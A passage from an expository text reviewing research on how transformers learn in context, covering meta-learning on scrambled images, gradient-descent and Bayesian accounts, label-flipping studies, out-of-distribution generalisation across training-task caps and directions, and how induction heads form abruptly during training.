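The transformer read a series of scrambled images with their labels and predicted the label of the next one. Its behaviour passed through three phases as the number of training tasks rose. With few tasks, it memorised them, so it could answer correctly from the first image and further examples made no difference. With more tasks, it improved as it read examples, but only on tasks from training, which means it was identifying them. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks. If it had been tested only on familiar tasks, its learning curve in the middle phase would have looked like evidence of general learning.

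The threshold is close to the one for regression, but the tasks and networks were different, so this may well be a coincidence.

Kirsch and colleagues then tested the digit-trained transformer on other scrambled image sets. Fashion MNIST has pictures of clothing, KMNIST has handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 has small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers. The scores below are for the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

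| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74% | 62% | 53% | 19% | 15% |
| LSTM | 25% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| VSML | 79% | 68% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| MAML | 54% | 48% | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| Gradient descent | 70% | 51% | 38% | 15% | 10% |

The transformer learned to classify clothing as well after training on digits as it did after training on clothing. It also did better than gradient descent on all five datasets, though gradient descent made only one update per example, which is not how it performs best. VSML, an earlier meta-learned system, did slightly better than the transformer, but its designers had built in the assumption that it should treat all inputs alike and all labels alike, which the transformer lacked.

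These results go further than the regression experiment because they include images, such as pictures of shoes, that are not scrambled digits. The network may still depend on one widely useful procedure, comparing images and copying the labels of similar ones. It could use this procedure on any of the sets because multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves which images are similar to each other. The procedure works much less well on photographs, where images of the same kind of object may have few pixels in common.

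Built-in knowledge greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR10. It rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained the transformer on digits as before. The transformer still acquired its learning procedure from digits, but it now worked on much better descriptions of the photographs. A fast learner may need both a general procedure and knowledge of the domain.

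### Memory and long plateaus

The LSTM may have scored poorly because its memory was too small. A network that learns in its activations has to keep everything it has learned from the prompt in memory. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures of different sizes, those with equally large memories learned about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed greatly. An LSTM has a fixed number of memory values, and doubling that number roughly quadruples the number of weights. A transformer keeps keys and values for every position in every layer, so its memory grows with the length of the prompt.

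A model's weights hold its learning procedure and any knowledge gained in training, while its memory limits how much the procedure can learn about a new task. A large model could therefore store a lot of knowledge and still learn little from a prompt.

Even with enough tasks and memory, training often stalled. In one run the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network memorised small irregularities in its training tasks and became slightly worse at unseen ones. Larger batches shortened these plateaus because averaging over more tasks made the gradients less noisy, but adding tasks to the training set lengthened them. Within a limit of 50,000 steps, a network could therefore fail to generalise if it had too few or too many training tasks.

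Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label shuffle in a fraction of each batch, which made training easier at the start. The network memorised this shuffle first and then learned the general procedure. They suggest that language may help in the same way, since it contains many small regularities that are easy to memorise. If so, uneven training data may be better than a uniform range of tasks, as it was in the Omniglot experiments of Chan and colleagues.

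### Whether the network runs gradient descent

None of these experiments explains how a network with fixed weights learns. One proposal is that its layers perform gradient descent on a small model that exists only in the activations.

Suppose the small model predicts $y = Wx$ and starts from $W = 0$. Its loss is half the average squared error over $N$ examples. After one gradient step of size $\eta$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

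$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is attention without the softmax, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as the keys and the example outputs as the values. A single attention layer can therefore compute the result of a gradient step, and further layers can compute further steps. In the earlier case, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$ in every example, steps of size 0.8 take the estimate of $w$ from 0 to 0.40, then 0.48, then 0.496.

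*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that attention-only transformers trained on simple regression problems learn to run gradient descent, and that deeper ones learn a faster variant. This is a stronger result than showing that a transformer could run gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular weights to carry out a given algorithm, and it is not obvious that training will find them.

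Other methods could give similar answers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes into account how quickly the gradient changes. In the example, such a method would go straight to 0.5. Both methods end up at nearly the same estimate, so researchers have to compare the estimates from layer to layer to tell them apart. The gradient-descent account still has supporters, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that a form of gradient descent may explain how transformers classify in context.

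Extending the argument from these small networks to language models is a much larger step. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises several objections. Researchers trained the small networks on sequences of example pairs from the same kind of task they later tested them on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The proposed weights are also unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the weights that produce the queries and keys would have to be zero, and the actual share is far lower. The step size in the construction also depends on the number of examples, and nobody has explained how a language model would set it.

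Shen and colleagues' main argument is about the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but the order of examples in a prompt affects a language model's predictions. LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than even versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples instead of putting them in its prompt. With up to eight examples, prompting generally worked better, and the two methods gave different probabilities to possible next words. On a news-classification test, fine-tuning gave 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

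These results are strong evidence against an exact equivalence between prompting and fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues could test only a few parts of the network, so some part of a language model may still run a rough version of gradient descent. Either way, a model that uses ten examples better than fine-tuning does must get much of its answer from what it already knows.

### Giving language models the wrong labels

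Researchers can't list the tasks in a language model's training data, but they can test whether it is identifying a familiar task by changing the labels in a prompt. If the model uses the examples only to identify the task, wrong labels should reduce its accuracy only slightly. A few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" would still show that the task is to judge opinions, even if half the labels were wrong.

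In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found that random labels made little difference, which seemed to support Xie and colleagues. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) note that most of those experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and prompts with 16 examples. They extended the comparison to GPT-3 and two families of models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets, and gave each model three kinds of prompt.

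- Correct labels allow a model to identify the task and to learn from the examples.
- Random labels still show what kind of task it is, but the pairing of inputs and labels contains no useful information.
- Abstract labels, such as 0 and 1 in place of "negative" and "positive", come without instructions and with a new random assignment in each prompt. The model has to learn from the pairs which label means what.

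With random labels, accuracy stayed above chance but hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about ten percentage points above chance after eight examples. With abstract labels, large models improved steadily as they saw more examples, while small ones did poorly however many they saw. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved but still did worse with abstract labels than with correct ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues obtained similar results in the same year and found that training a model to follow instructions strengthened its reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new ones.

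Small models can thus identify tasks, but learning from the pairs improves with scale. Together, these processes explain GPT-3's steeper learning curves better than either does alone. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition between them did worse at in-context learning.

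### What flipped labels add

When the examples in a prompt have random labels, the usual answer is still correct. Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to call positive reviews negative, contrary to what it learned in training. Results since 2025 are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) claims in its subtitle that small language models "cannot flip their labels". *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with one to two billion weights, could learn from flipped examples. These findings may be compatible, since a model can become more accurate on the flipped task and still give the usual answer most of the time.

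In the second study, two small models that gained little or nothing from ordinary examples did gain from flipped ones, possibly because only the flipped examples contained something the models hadn't already learned. Models with attention gained most as the number of examples increased.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model reads a series of movements and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, a model that only read examples in its prompt performed very poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when combined with examples in the prompt. It overcame the model's expectation about what the answers meant, which prompt examples alone could not do.

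The model may treat each example as evidence against a strong initial expectation. Suppose it starts by treating the usual labels as a thousand times more likely than the flipped ones, and each flipped example halves that ratio. After five examples the usual labels are still about 30 times more likely, and the model appears to have learned nothing. After ten, the two are about equally likely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a mathematical model of this general kind to reports of financial news. Its predictions of how far a language model would adopt flipped labels correlated at 0.96 with the actual results on data not used for fitting. The language model needed many more examples to flip labels than to adopt a persona.

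This broadly fits Xie and colleagues' account, but there is evidence that language models aren't strictly Bayesian. A Bayesian forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average. The coin learner, for example, starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.68 after a head or 0.32 after a tail. It assigns both outcomes equal probability, so the average of its next forecast is still 0.5. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models violated this condition on data whose order shouldn't matter. The models may combine evidence in a roughly sensible way without following Bayes' rule.

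*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes identifying tasks and learning them to different attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. To check whether the two processes work independently, it disables one set of heads at a time in tests with flipped labels. For prompts that combine several tasks, it proposes that the model uses separate heads to learn each task's labels.

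Examples can also have too much influence. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes cases in which the labels in a prompt override the meaning of the text to be classified. So language models don't always fall back on what they learned in training when a prompt conflicts with it.

However, a model that follows flipped or abstract labels has learned very little from the examples. There are only two ways to assign two labels to two classes, so the examples need to supply one bit of information. For three classes there are six ways, or about 2.6 bits. The model already knows how to tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one, and Pan and colleagues accept that matching new labels to old concepts could count as an advanced form of identification. The regression networks, by contrast, had to work out eight numbers they had never seen.

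In Breslow and colleagues' experiment with strings of binary digits, the models had to work out how to transform one string into another, so their partial success is hard to explain as a change of labels. A model could still have built the rule from operations seen in training, such as reversing digits or setting them to zero.

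## How far in-context learning reaches beyond the training tasks

Small transformers can learn linear formulas and scrambled images that were absent from their training, but those tasks had a lot in common with the training tasks. Suppose a learner has trained on coins whose probability of heads lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A new task can then differ from its training in three degrees:

1. It can be a new draw from the trained range, such as a coin that lands heads 37% of the time.
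2. It can be a task of the same kind outside that range, such as a coin that lands heads 95% of the time.
3. It can be a task of another kind, such as a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails.

The 95% coin and the alternating coin are out-of-distribution tasks, because training could not have produced them. The acquired-skill and broad-training views disagree about how well a fast learner will do on them.

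### New draws from the trained range

Transformers that have trained on enough tasks handle new tasks from the same family well, as Raventós and colleagues found with linear formulas. This remains true when the training mixes several families of task. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on input-output sequences from different families of function. One family contained dense linear functions, which multiply each of 20 input numbers by its own weight and add the results. Another contained sparse linear functions, in which only two of the 20 weights are nonzero.

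The family matters because 16 examples are too few to determine 20 unknown weights, but they can be enough for a learner that correctly assumes only two weights are non-zero. After 16 examples, a transformer trained on an equal mix of both families did about as well as transformers trained on just one, so it apparently inferred the right assumption from the examples. On functions with three to seven non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two single-family transformers.

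Broader training made the coin learner slower on the two coins that the narrow learner was trained on. Adding a second family of functions barely hurt this transformer's performance, presumably because a few examples are enough to tell dense functions from sparse ones.

### Training on part of a sphere

Testing tasks outside the trained range requires a clear boundary between what training covered and what it left out. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, drew one on the surface of a sphere. Each task was a list $w$ of ten weights, and the output for an input $x$ was

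$$y = w \cdot x.$$

The researchers used only weight vectors of length 1, so every task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Two tasks were similar if the angle between their vectors was small.

If the space of tasks were a globe, the training tasks would all come from a cap around the north pole. A cap with a half-angle of 15° covers a small polar region, one of 90° covers the northern hemisphere, and one of 180° covers the whole globe. Task diversity here means how much of the space the training tasks cover. The number of different tasks was not a constraint, because each training sequence used a newly drawn task.

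The researchers trained 12 transformers, each on a different cap, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They then gave each one 50 examples of a task and measured its error, using test tasks from narrow bands at every distance from the pole. Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and badly outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, so training didn't have to cover the whole sphere. When the researchers added random noise to the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

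### Why the ideal predictor stays near the cap

The predictor with the lowest possible training loss could not have done this. It is again the Bayesian average over the training tasks, so it gives no weight to tasks outside the cap, however well they fit the examples.

Let $v$ be the centre of the cap and $\varphi$ its half-angle. Every task in the cap satisfies $w \cdot v \ge \cos\varphi$, so any average of them does too, including the ideal predictor's estimate. When $\varphi$ is 120°, $\cos\varphi$ is −0.5, but the task at the opposite pole has $w \cdot v = -1$. The estimate of that task must therefore be off by at least 0.5 along $v$, even after a million examples.

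Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers reached beyond the cap because they failed to fit the Bayesian solution. Raventós and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about transformers trained on a limited number of tasks. Above the threshold, the transformers behaved much like ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that best fit the examples and assumes nothing about where those weights lie. The match wasn't exact, since without noise least squares makes no errors after ten examples, while the transformers still made small ones.

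When examples were scarce, transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside their own caps, because they had already learned roughly where the answer would be. But with many examples, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. The two coin learners showed the same trade-off, though no engineer designed these transformers to make it.

### How much a 120° cap covers

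"The whole sphere" sounds like a long way beyond a 120° cap, but most of a sphere's surface in ten dimensions lies near its equator. In $d$ dimensions, the share of the surface inside a cap of half-angle $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{\int_0^{\varphi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta}.$$

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the surface in 3 dimensions | Share of the surface in 10 dimensions |
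|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

By this measure, the 120° transformer had to generalise only to the remaining 6% of the task space, or 1% when outputs were noisy. A sceptic could reasonably say that training had covered almost all of that space.

The gap can also be measured by angle. The opposite pole is 60° from the nearest task in a 120° cap, in any number of dimensions. Goddard and colleagues found that the threshold stayed near 120° when they changed the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a cap of that size leaves out a quarter of the surface, so the near-complete coverage in ten dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The threshold was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers.

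Some generalisation appeared well below the threshold. Transformers trained on caps of about 45° or more did better near the opposite pole than the ideal Bayesian predictor for those caps, although they were still far from accurate. In ten dimensions, a 45° cap covers less than 1% of the sphere's surface. Transformers trained on caps of at least 45° could also learn tasks inside the sphere, where the weights are smaller than any in training.

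The threshold varied with the type of task. It was about 135° when the transformers had to sort inputs into two classes. When each task was a small neural network with 12 weights, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the weights. Some threshold appeared in each of these settings, but it was not always 120°.

### Coverage and number of tasks together

Those transformers saw a new task in every sequence. To find out how coverage interacts with the number of different tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more, combining the 12 cap sizes with ten numbers of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and repeating every combination four times. Three phases emerged:

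- With few tasks, the transformers fitted the training data but did poorly on new tasks even inside the cap. They had learned only in their weights.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they learned new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they learned new tasks both inside and outside.

The number of tasks needed also depended on the size of the cap. Transformers with few tasks scattered over a wide cap did badly even near its centre, possibly because the tasks were too far apart. A developer who counted only the tasks could not tell the second phase from the third. This matters for the broad-training view because a million similar tasks may extend a system's reach less than a few thousand well-spread ones.

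### Outside the range in other families

A sphere has no natural edge, and all its regions look alike. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a less symmetrical case, in which the tasks were waves of different frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were so rare that at most about 100 would turn up in a billion training sequences. The transformers' predictions held up at fairly uncommon frequencies but broke down as the frequencies became rare enough to count as outside the training distribution.

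Transformers had similar trouble with linear functions. A transformer trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, and vice versa. Both families are linear, but the sparse-trained transformer's fast learning depended on most of a function's weights being zero, so dense functions were effectively a different kind of task for it. Whether a new task counts as the same kind depends partly on the assumptions the learner has come to rely on.

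### Tasks of another kind

Yadlowsky and colleagues also trained a transformer on straight lines and waves, then tested it on points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave made up most of the sum. When both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and did not follow the examples, even though the transformer had learned to predict lines and waves separately. A transformer trained only on lines at least approximated the straight line that best fitted the points.

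In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, one each on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, and tested each on the other two families. For comparison, they took an ordinary model from the family that transformer was trained on and fitted it to the same examples by gradient descent. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error approached that of the ordinary model. For instance, when given examples of a quadratic function, the transformer trained on linear functions looked for the best linear fit.

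Linear models often make especially large errors when the number of examples equals the number of unknown weights, because they then have just enough weights to fit every example exactly, and often need extreme values to do so. The linear and quadratic transformers had 20 inputs, and their errors on unfamiliar families showed the same pattern, peaking at 20 examples.

This account also fits the experiment with spherical caps. A task at the opposite pole is still a linear function, so a transformer that has learned to fit linear functions can learn it with the same procedure. That procedure would fail on a wave, no matter which part of the sphere the training tasks came from.

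Wang and colleagues then trained a transformer on all three families and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and square roots. It did about as well on each as the best of the three specialists. They also prove that, for mixtures of linear tasks, a well-trained model gives more weight to the training tasks that fit the examples best and to those whose inputs resemble the ones in the prompt. Choosing among trained families this way is closer to task identification than to inventing a new method.

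The choice can still be useful. On all four unfamiliar families, the best specialist was the one trained on neural networks, which can approximate a very wide range of functions. A system whose training includes a flexible enough family could therefore give good answers on many other kinds of tasks while still using a trained procedure.

### New labels for old functions

Pan and colleagues took language models' ability to use meaningless labels as evidence that the models learn from the examples. Wang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends. In their task, a transformer had to apply a hidden linear function to an input, find an example with a similar result, and copy its label. They trained one transformer with about 100 possible shifts in the labels, another with about 900, and a third with about 1,900. Only the third, which had the most varied labels, did well on labels it had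 never seen.

The researchers then kept the unfamiliar labels but replaced the linear function with a quadratic one. All three transformers failed, even though the correct label was almost always in the prompt. To copy the right label, a model has to identify which example is similar to the new input, and these transformers could do that only for linear functions. Varied training had made their copying general but had not broadened their ability to identify similar examples.

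Kirsch and colleagues' digit-trained transformer may have coped with pictures of clothing because its judgement of similarity still worked on them.

### Why directions may matter more than regions

These experiments show where particular networks fail, but they don't provide a rule for predicting failure. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives one for a simplified transformer. Suppose each task has three weights, and every training task uses either the first weight alone or the second alone. A task that uses both has zero probability in training, but it lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning that it is a sum of multiples of them. A task that uses the third weight lies outside the span.

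Kwon and colleagues prove that, with enough training data and a long enough prompt, the simplified transformer learns any task in the span as well as the noise allows. Outside it, the expected squared error is

$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of independent directions in the training tasks, $\theta$ is the angle between the test tasks and the span, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With ten directions and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°. An error of 10 is what a model would get by always answering zero, so at a right angle the examples are no help at all. More examples do not reduce the error, because the trained weights discard everything outside the span.

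On this theory, a model appears to generalise to new tasks because its training already covered all the directions those tasks use. This favours broad training, because covering every direction takes far fewer tasks than covering every region. For example, ten suitable directions span a ten-dimensional space.

The theory does not explain the 120° threshold, though. Even a 15° cap contains tasks that lean slightly in every direction, so its span is the whole space, yet the transformers trained on narrow caps failed outside them.

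It also conflicts with the results on sparse functions. Any dense linear function is a sum of sparse ones, so the sparse-trained transformer should have learned dense functions easily. The difference probably comes from the architecture. The simplified transformer has one layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax step). Its best weights depend only on how much the training tasks vary in each direction, so it can't exploit the fact that each task's function has just one or two nonzero weights. A deeper transformer can specialise in sparse tasks and may lose its ability to learn dense ones as a result.

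Kwon and colleagues checked their theory's predictions on a six-layer transformer with softmax. As predicted, it learned tasks between two trained groups and failed outside their span. Another such transformer, trained on three fixed wave shapes one at a time, could then predict mixtures of them. Those mixtures have only three unknown amounts. In the earlier experiment, where the transformer failed on sums of a line and a wave, the wave's frequency changed from task to task. The transformer had to find the frequency as well as the amounts, and its training had never required it to do both at once.

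### When more tasks make things worse

Training tasks can vary in a direction, but only slightly. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate what happens when training and test tasks vary by different amounts in each direction. A simple version of their measure of mismatch divides the test tasks' variance in each direction by the training tasks' variance in that direction, then averages the ratios. A higher average means a worse match.

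Suppose there are two directions, and the training tasks have a variance of 1.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Test tasks from the same distribution score

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1.6}{1.6} + \frac{0.4}{0.4}\right) = 1.$$

If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, the score is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2/1.6 = 0.625$. If they vary only in the second, it is $\frac{1}{2} \times 2/0.4 = 2.5$. The total variance is the same in both cases, but the learner is much worse prepared for the second because the training tasks varied less in that direction. The full measure also accounts for short prompts, noisy outputs and a limited number of training tasks.

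Training on more distinct tasks from the same distribution reduced the error when the test tasks matched that distribution, but could raise it when the test tasks used directions that were weakly represented there. The extra tasks may fit the model more closely to the training distribution, which hurts when the test tasks differ from it. The broad-training view should therefore specify that additional tasks need to widen the distribution, because sampling a narrow one more thoroughly can make a system more specialised.

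Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution isn't always best. With few training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them on fewer directions so the model learns those well. Concentrating them too much makes the model worse again, and the benefit shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

Their measure may help explain why narrow caps fail. Tasks in a 15° cap vary in every direction, but only slightly in directions away from the pole. This is only an analogy, because the calculation assumes tasks are centred on zero, and those in a cap are not.

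Like Kwon and colleagues, they derived their result for linear functions and one layer of linear attention, as the number of dimensions grows without limit. They then tested it on a two-layer transformer with softmax that learned linear functions of 20 inputs. The full measure ranked different sets of test tasks by difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple ratio. The measure therefore also works on a different architecture, at least for linear tasks.

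### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar inputs

A familiar rule can also become hard to learn if the inputs look different from those in training. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse one layer of ordinary softmax attention. The inputs come from a fixed set of $K$ orthogonal vectors. To predict the output for a new input, the layer has to find the examples with the same input, which it should do by giving them high attention scores.

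Replacing the inputs with vectors at right angles to all the trained ones makes every attention score equal, so the model spreads its attention evenly over the examples and does no better than guessing. The same can happen inside the span of the trained inputs. With four trained inputs, for example, the vector that combines them in equal amounts also gets equal scores, because training taught the model to respond to the differences between the inputs and this vector contains only what they have in common.

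Lying within the span therefore doesn't guarantee success when the inputs change, although in Kwon and colleagues' theory it was enough when the tasks changed. Goddard and colleagues found that more varied training inputs can help. When they drew these inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere, the transformers began to handle inputs from outside the cap once the cap's half-angle reached about 105°, though this threshold was less clear than the one for tasks.

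Deng and colleagues compared their theory with results from BERT, an older language model. A version trained on pairs of sentences from fiction was tested on government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, and it made more errors on text that was less like fiction. This resembles what the theory predicts, but the model was an ordinary trained classifier that did not learn from examples in a prompt, so the result is weak support for a theory of in-context learning.

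### What carries over to language models

Most of these experiments used linear tasks, which made it easy to measure how new a task was, because the similarity of two linear functions can be measured by the angle between their weights. Nobody has a comparable measure of how similar translating a poem is to summarising a contract, so nobody can say whether a language model's training covers 60° or 120° of the tasks people give it. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiments with a model that read numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but could not get it to train properly.

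The proofs about spans and matching directions also depend on linear attention. A single layer of linear attention cannot switch between procedures according to the examples, but Yadlowsky and colleagues' deeper transformers clearly could. Language models have many layers of softmax attention, so they may specialise more than the theory allows, or combine what they have learned in ways it doesn't describe. They have also been trained on far more kinds of task than any network in these experiments, so the limits of a transformer trained on three families of function are weak evidence about how many families a language model can draw on.

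Wang and colleagues therefore tested Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. In one test, the model had to answer a familiar question with the answer spelled backwards, such as "evitisop" for "positive". It more often reversed the word in the question instead. Reversing a given word is the more common exercise, so the model seems to have fallen back on the more familiar procedure.

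In another test, a random linear rule assigned each word one of ten labels, based on the list of numbers the model uses to represent that word. Llama-3-8B scored close to 10%, the rate for guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word–label pairs 20 times, which let it copy earlier answers. A small transformer trained specifically on such random rules learned to do the task, so the task was possible.

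But the test was very severe. The rule had nothing to do with the meaning or spelling of the words, so a person given the same list would almost certainly have guessed too. Llama-3-8B is also much weaker than current models. The result does rule out the idea that training on a huge range of text automatically produces a model that can learn any rule, though few supporters of broad training claim that much. They would expect a model to learn new rules that share some structure with the world its training text describes, and a random rule shares none.

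## Whether the ability to learn appears suddenly

The all-at-once view predicts that a system will get better at learning chess endings, protein facts and an invented grammar at about the same moment. Researchers have found many sudden changes in trained networks, but "sudden" can mean several things:

- **During training:** a network shows no sign of an ability for thousands of steps and then acquires it within a few hundred.
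- **As training tasks become more varied:** a network trained on somewhat more tasks can do something that an otherwise identical network can't.
- **Across unrelated domains:** a network improves at learning many different subjects together.

A sudden improvement in learning about one domain doesn't imply a sudden improvement in another. A network might abruptly become good at learning chess endings, and just as abruptly become good at learning protein facts a month later. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a change that improves learning in unrelated domains at the same time.

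### How an induction head works

The best-studied sudden change during training is the formation of induction heads, which transformers use to copy labels in the Omniglot task. They work the same way on ordinary text. Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "leys". A head in an early layer records at "leys" that "Durs" came before it. When "Durs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that record and copies "leys". A standard transformer needs two layers for this, because the later head uses what the earlier one wrote. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so it can complete a repeated string of random tokens that the model never saw in training.

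Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms). A model at that stage typically gave the correct token at most $e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$ times as much probability late in a text as near the start. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the difference had risen to about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability. The difference then stayed there for the rest of training, in models of many sizes.

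Induction heads formed in the same period, which was perhaps 1–2% of training for large models. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The overall training loss fell only slightly faster than usual for a while, leaving a small bump in the curve. Even a small bump is notable because the curve averages over every kind of token, and a model could learn an ability such as arithmetic without visibly changing it.

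Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions before and after the change on the opening of a Harry Potter book. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when it came up again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

### Whether the circuit causes the improvement

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear at the same time because they have a common cause. For example, the models may have learned at that point to combine information across layers, which would help with induction heads and much else. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each attention key could mix in the previous token's key. This does the early layer's job, so a single layer can form the circuit. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning,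 and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

They also disabled individual heads in small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where they had only about 15 snapshots of training, and they describe the evidence for those models as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to models somewhat larger than the small ones. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance at learning artificial sequences from context once their induction heads were disabled. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

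*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that disabling a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Altering the architecture gives better evidence about the cause, but it made the biggest difference in small models.

### Why the change is abrupt

Gradient descent takes small steps, so it isn't obvious why an ability would appear suddenly. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, worked out an explanation using a much simpler version of Chan and colleagues' Omniglot experiments. The network had two attention layers, each with one head, followed by a small classifier. It saw eight labelled items and had to choose one of 32 labels for a new item.

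The network first slowly learned to guess one of the labels in the context, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Its accuracy on new classes then rose suddenly to nearly perfect as an induction head formed.

Reddy reduced the process to three numbers, all of which start at zero. The number $\beta$ is how strongly the early layer links each label to the item before it, $\alpha$ is how strongly the later layer matches the new item to those links, and $\xi$ is how well the classifier recognises a label that attention has copied. With $N$ examples and $K$ possible labels, the loss is

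$$\log\left[1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (K-N)e^{-z'}\right],$$

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}.$$

At the start, the loss is $\log 32$, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among all the labels. Changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ has no effect yet, because their effect is multiplied by $\xi$, which is zero. Only changing $\xi$ can reduce the loss, and it does so slowly. As $\xi$ grows, the loss falls towards $\log 8$, the loss from guessing uniformly among the labels in the context.

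But a larger $\xi$ also makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ more useful, and they strengthen each other. The fraction in the formula for $y$ is only 1/9 when $\beta$ is 0, so most of any increase in $\alpha$ is wasted, but the fraction rises to 0.87 when $\beta$ is 4. Each improvement therefore speeds up the next, and the loss drops quickly towards zero.

Reddy tested this account by removing the slow phase. If there are only eight labels and every sequence contains all of them, guessing a label from the context is no better than guessing at random from all eight, so training does little to develop $\xi$. In this setup, only two of six networks learned to use the examples, and the other four reached a worse solution. The result supports the idea that an easier skill has to come first. Reddy notes that larger models may use other mechanisms.

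### What sets the waiting time

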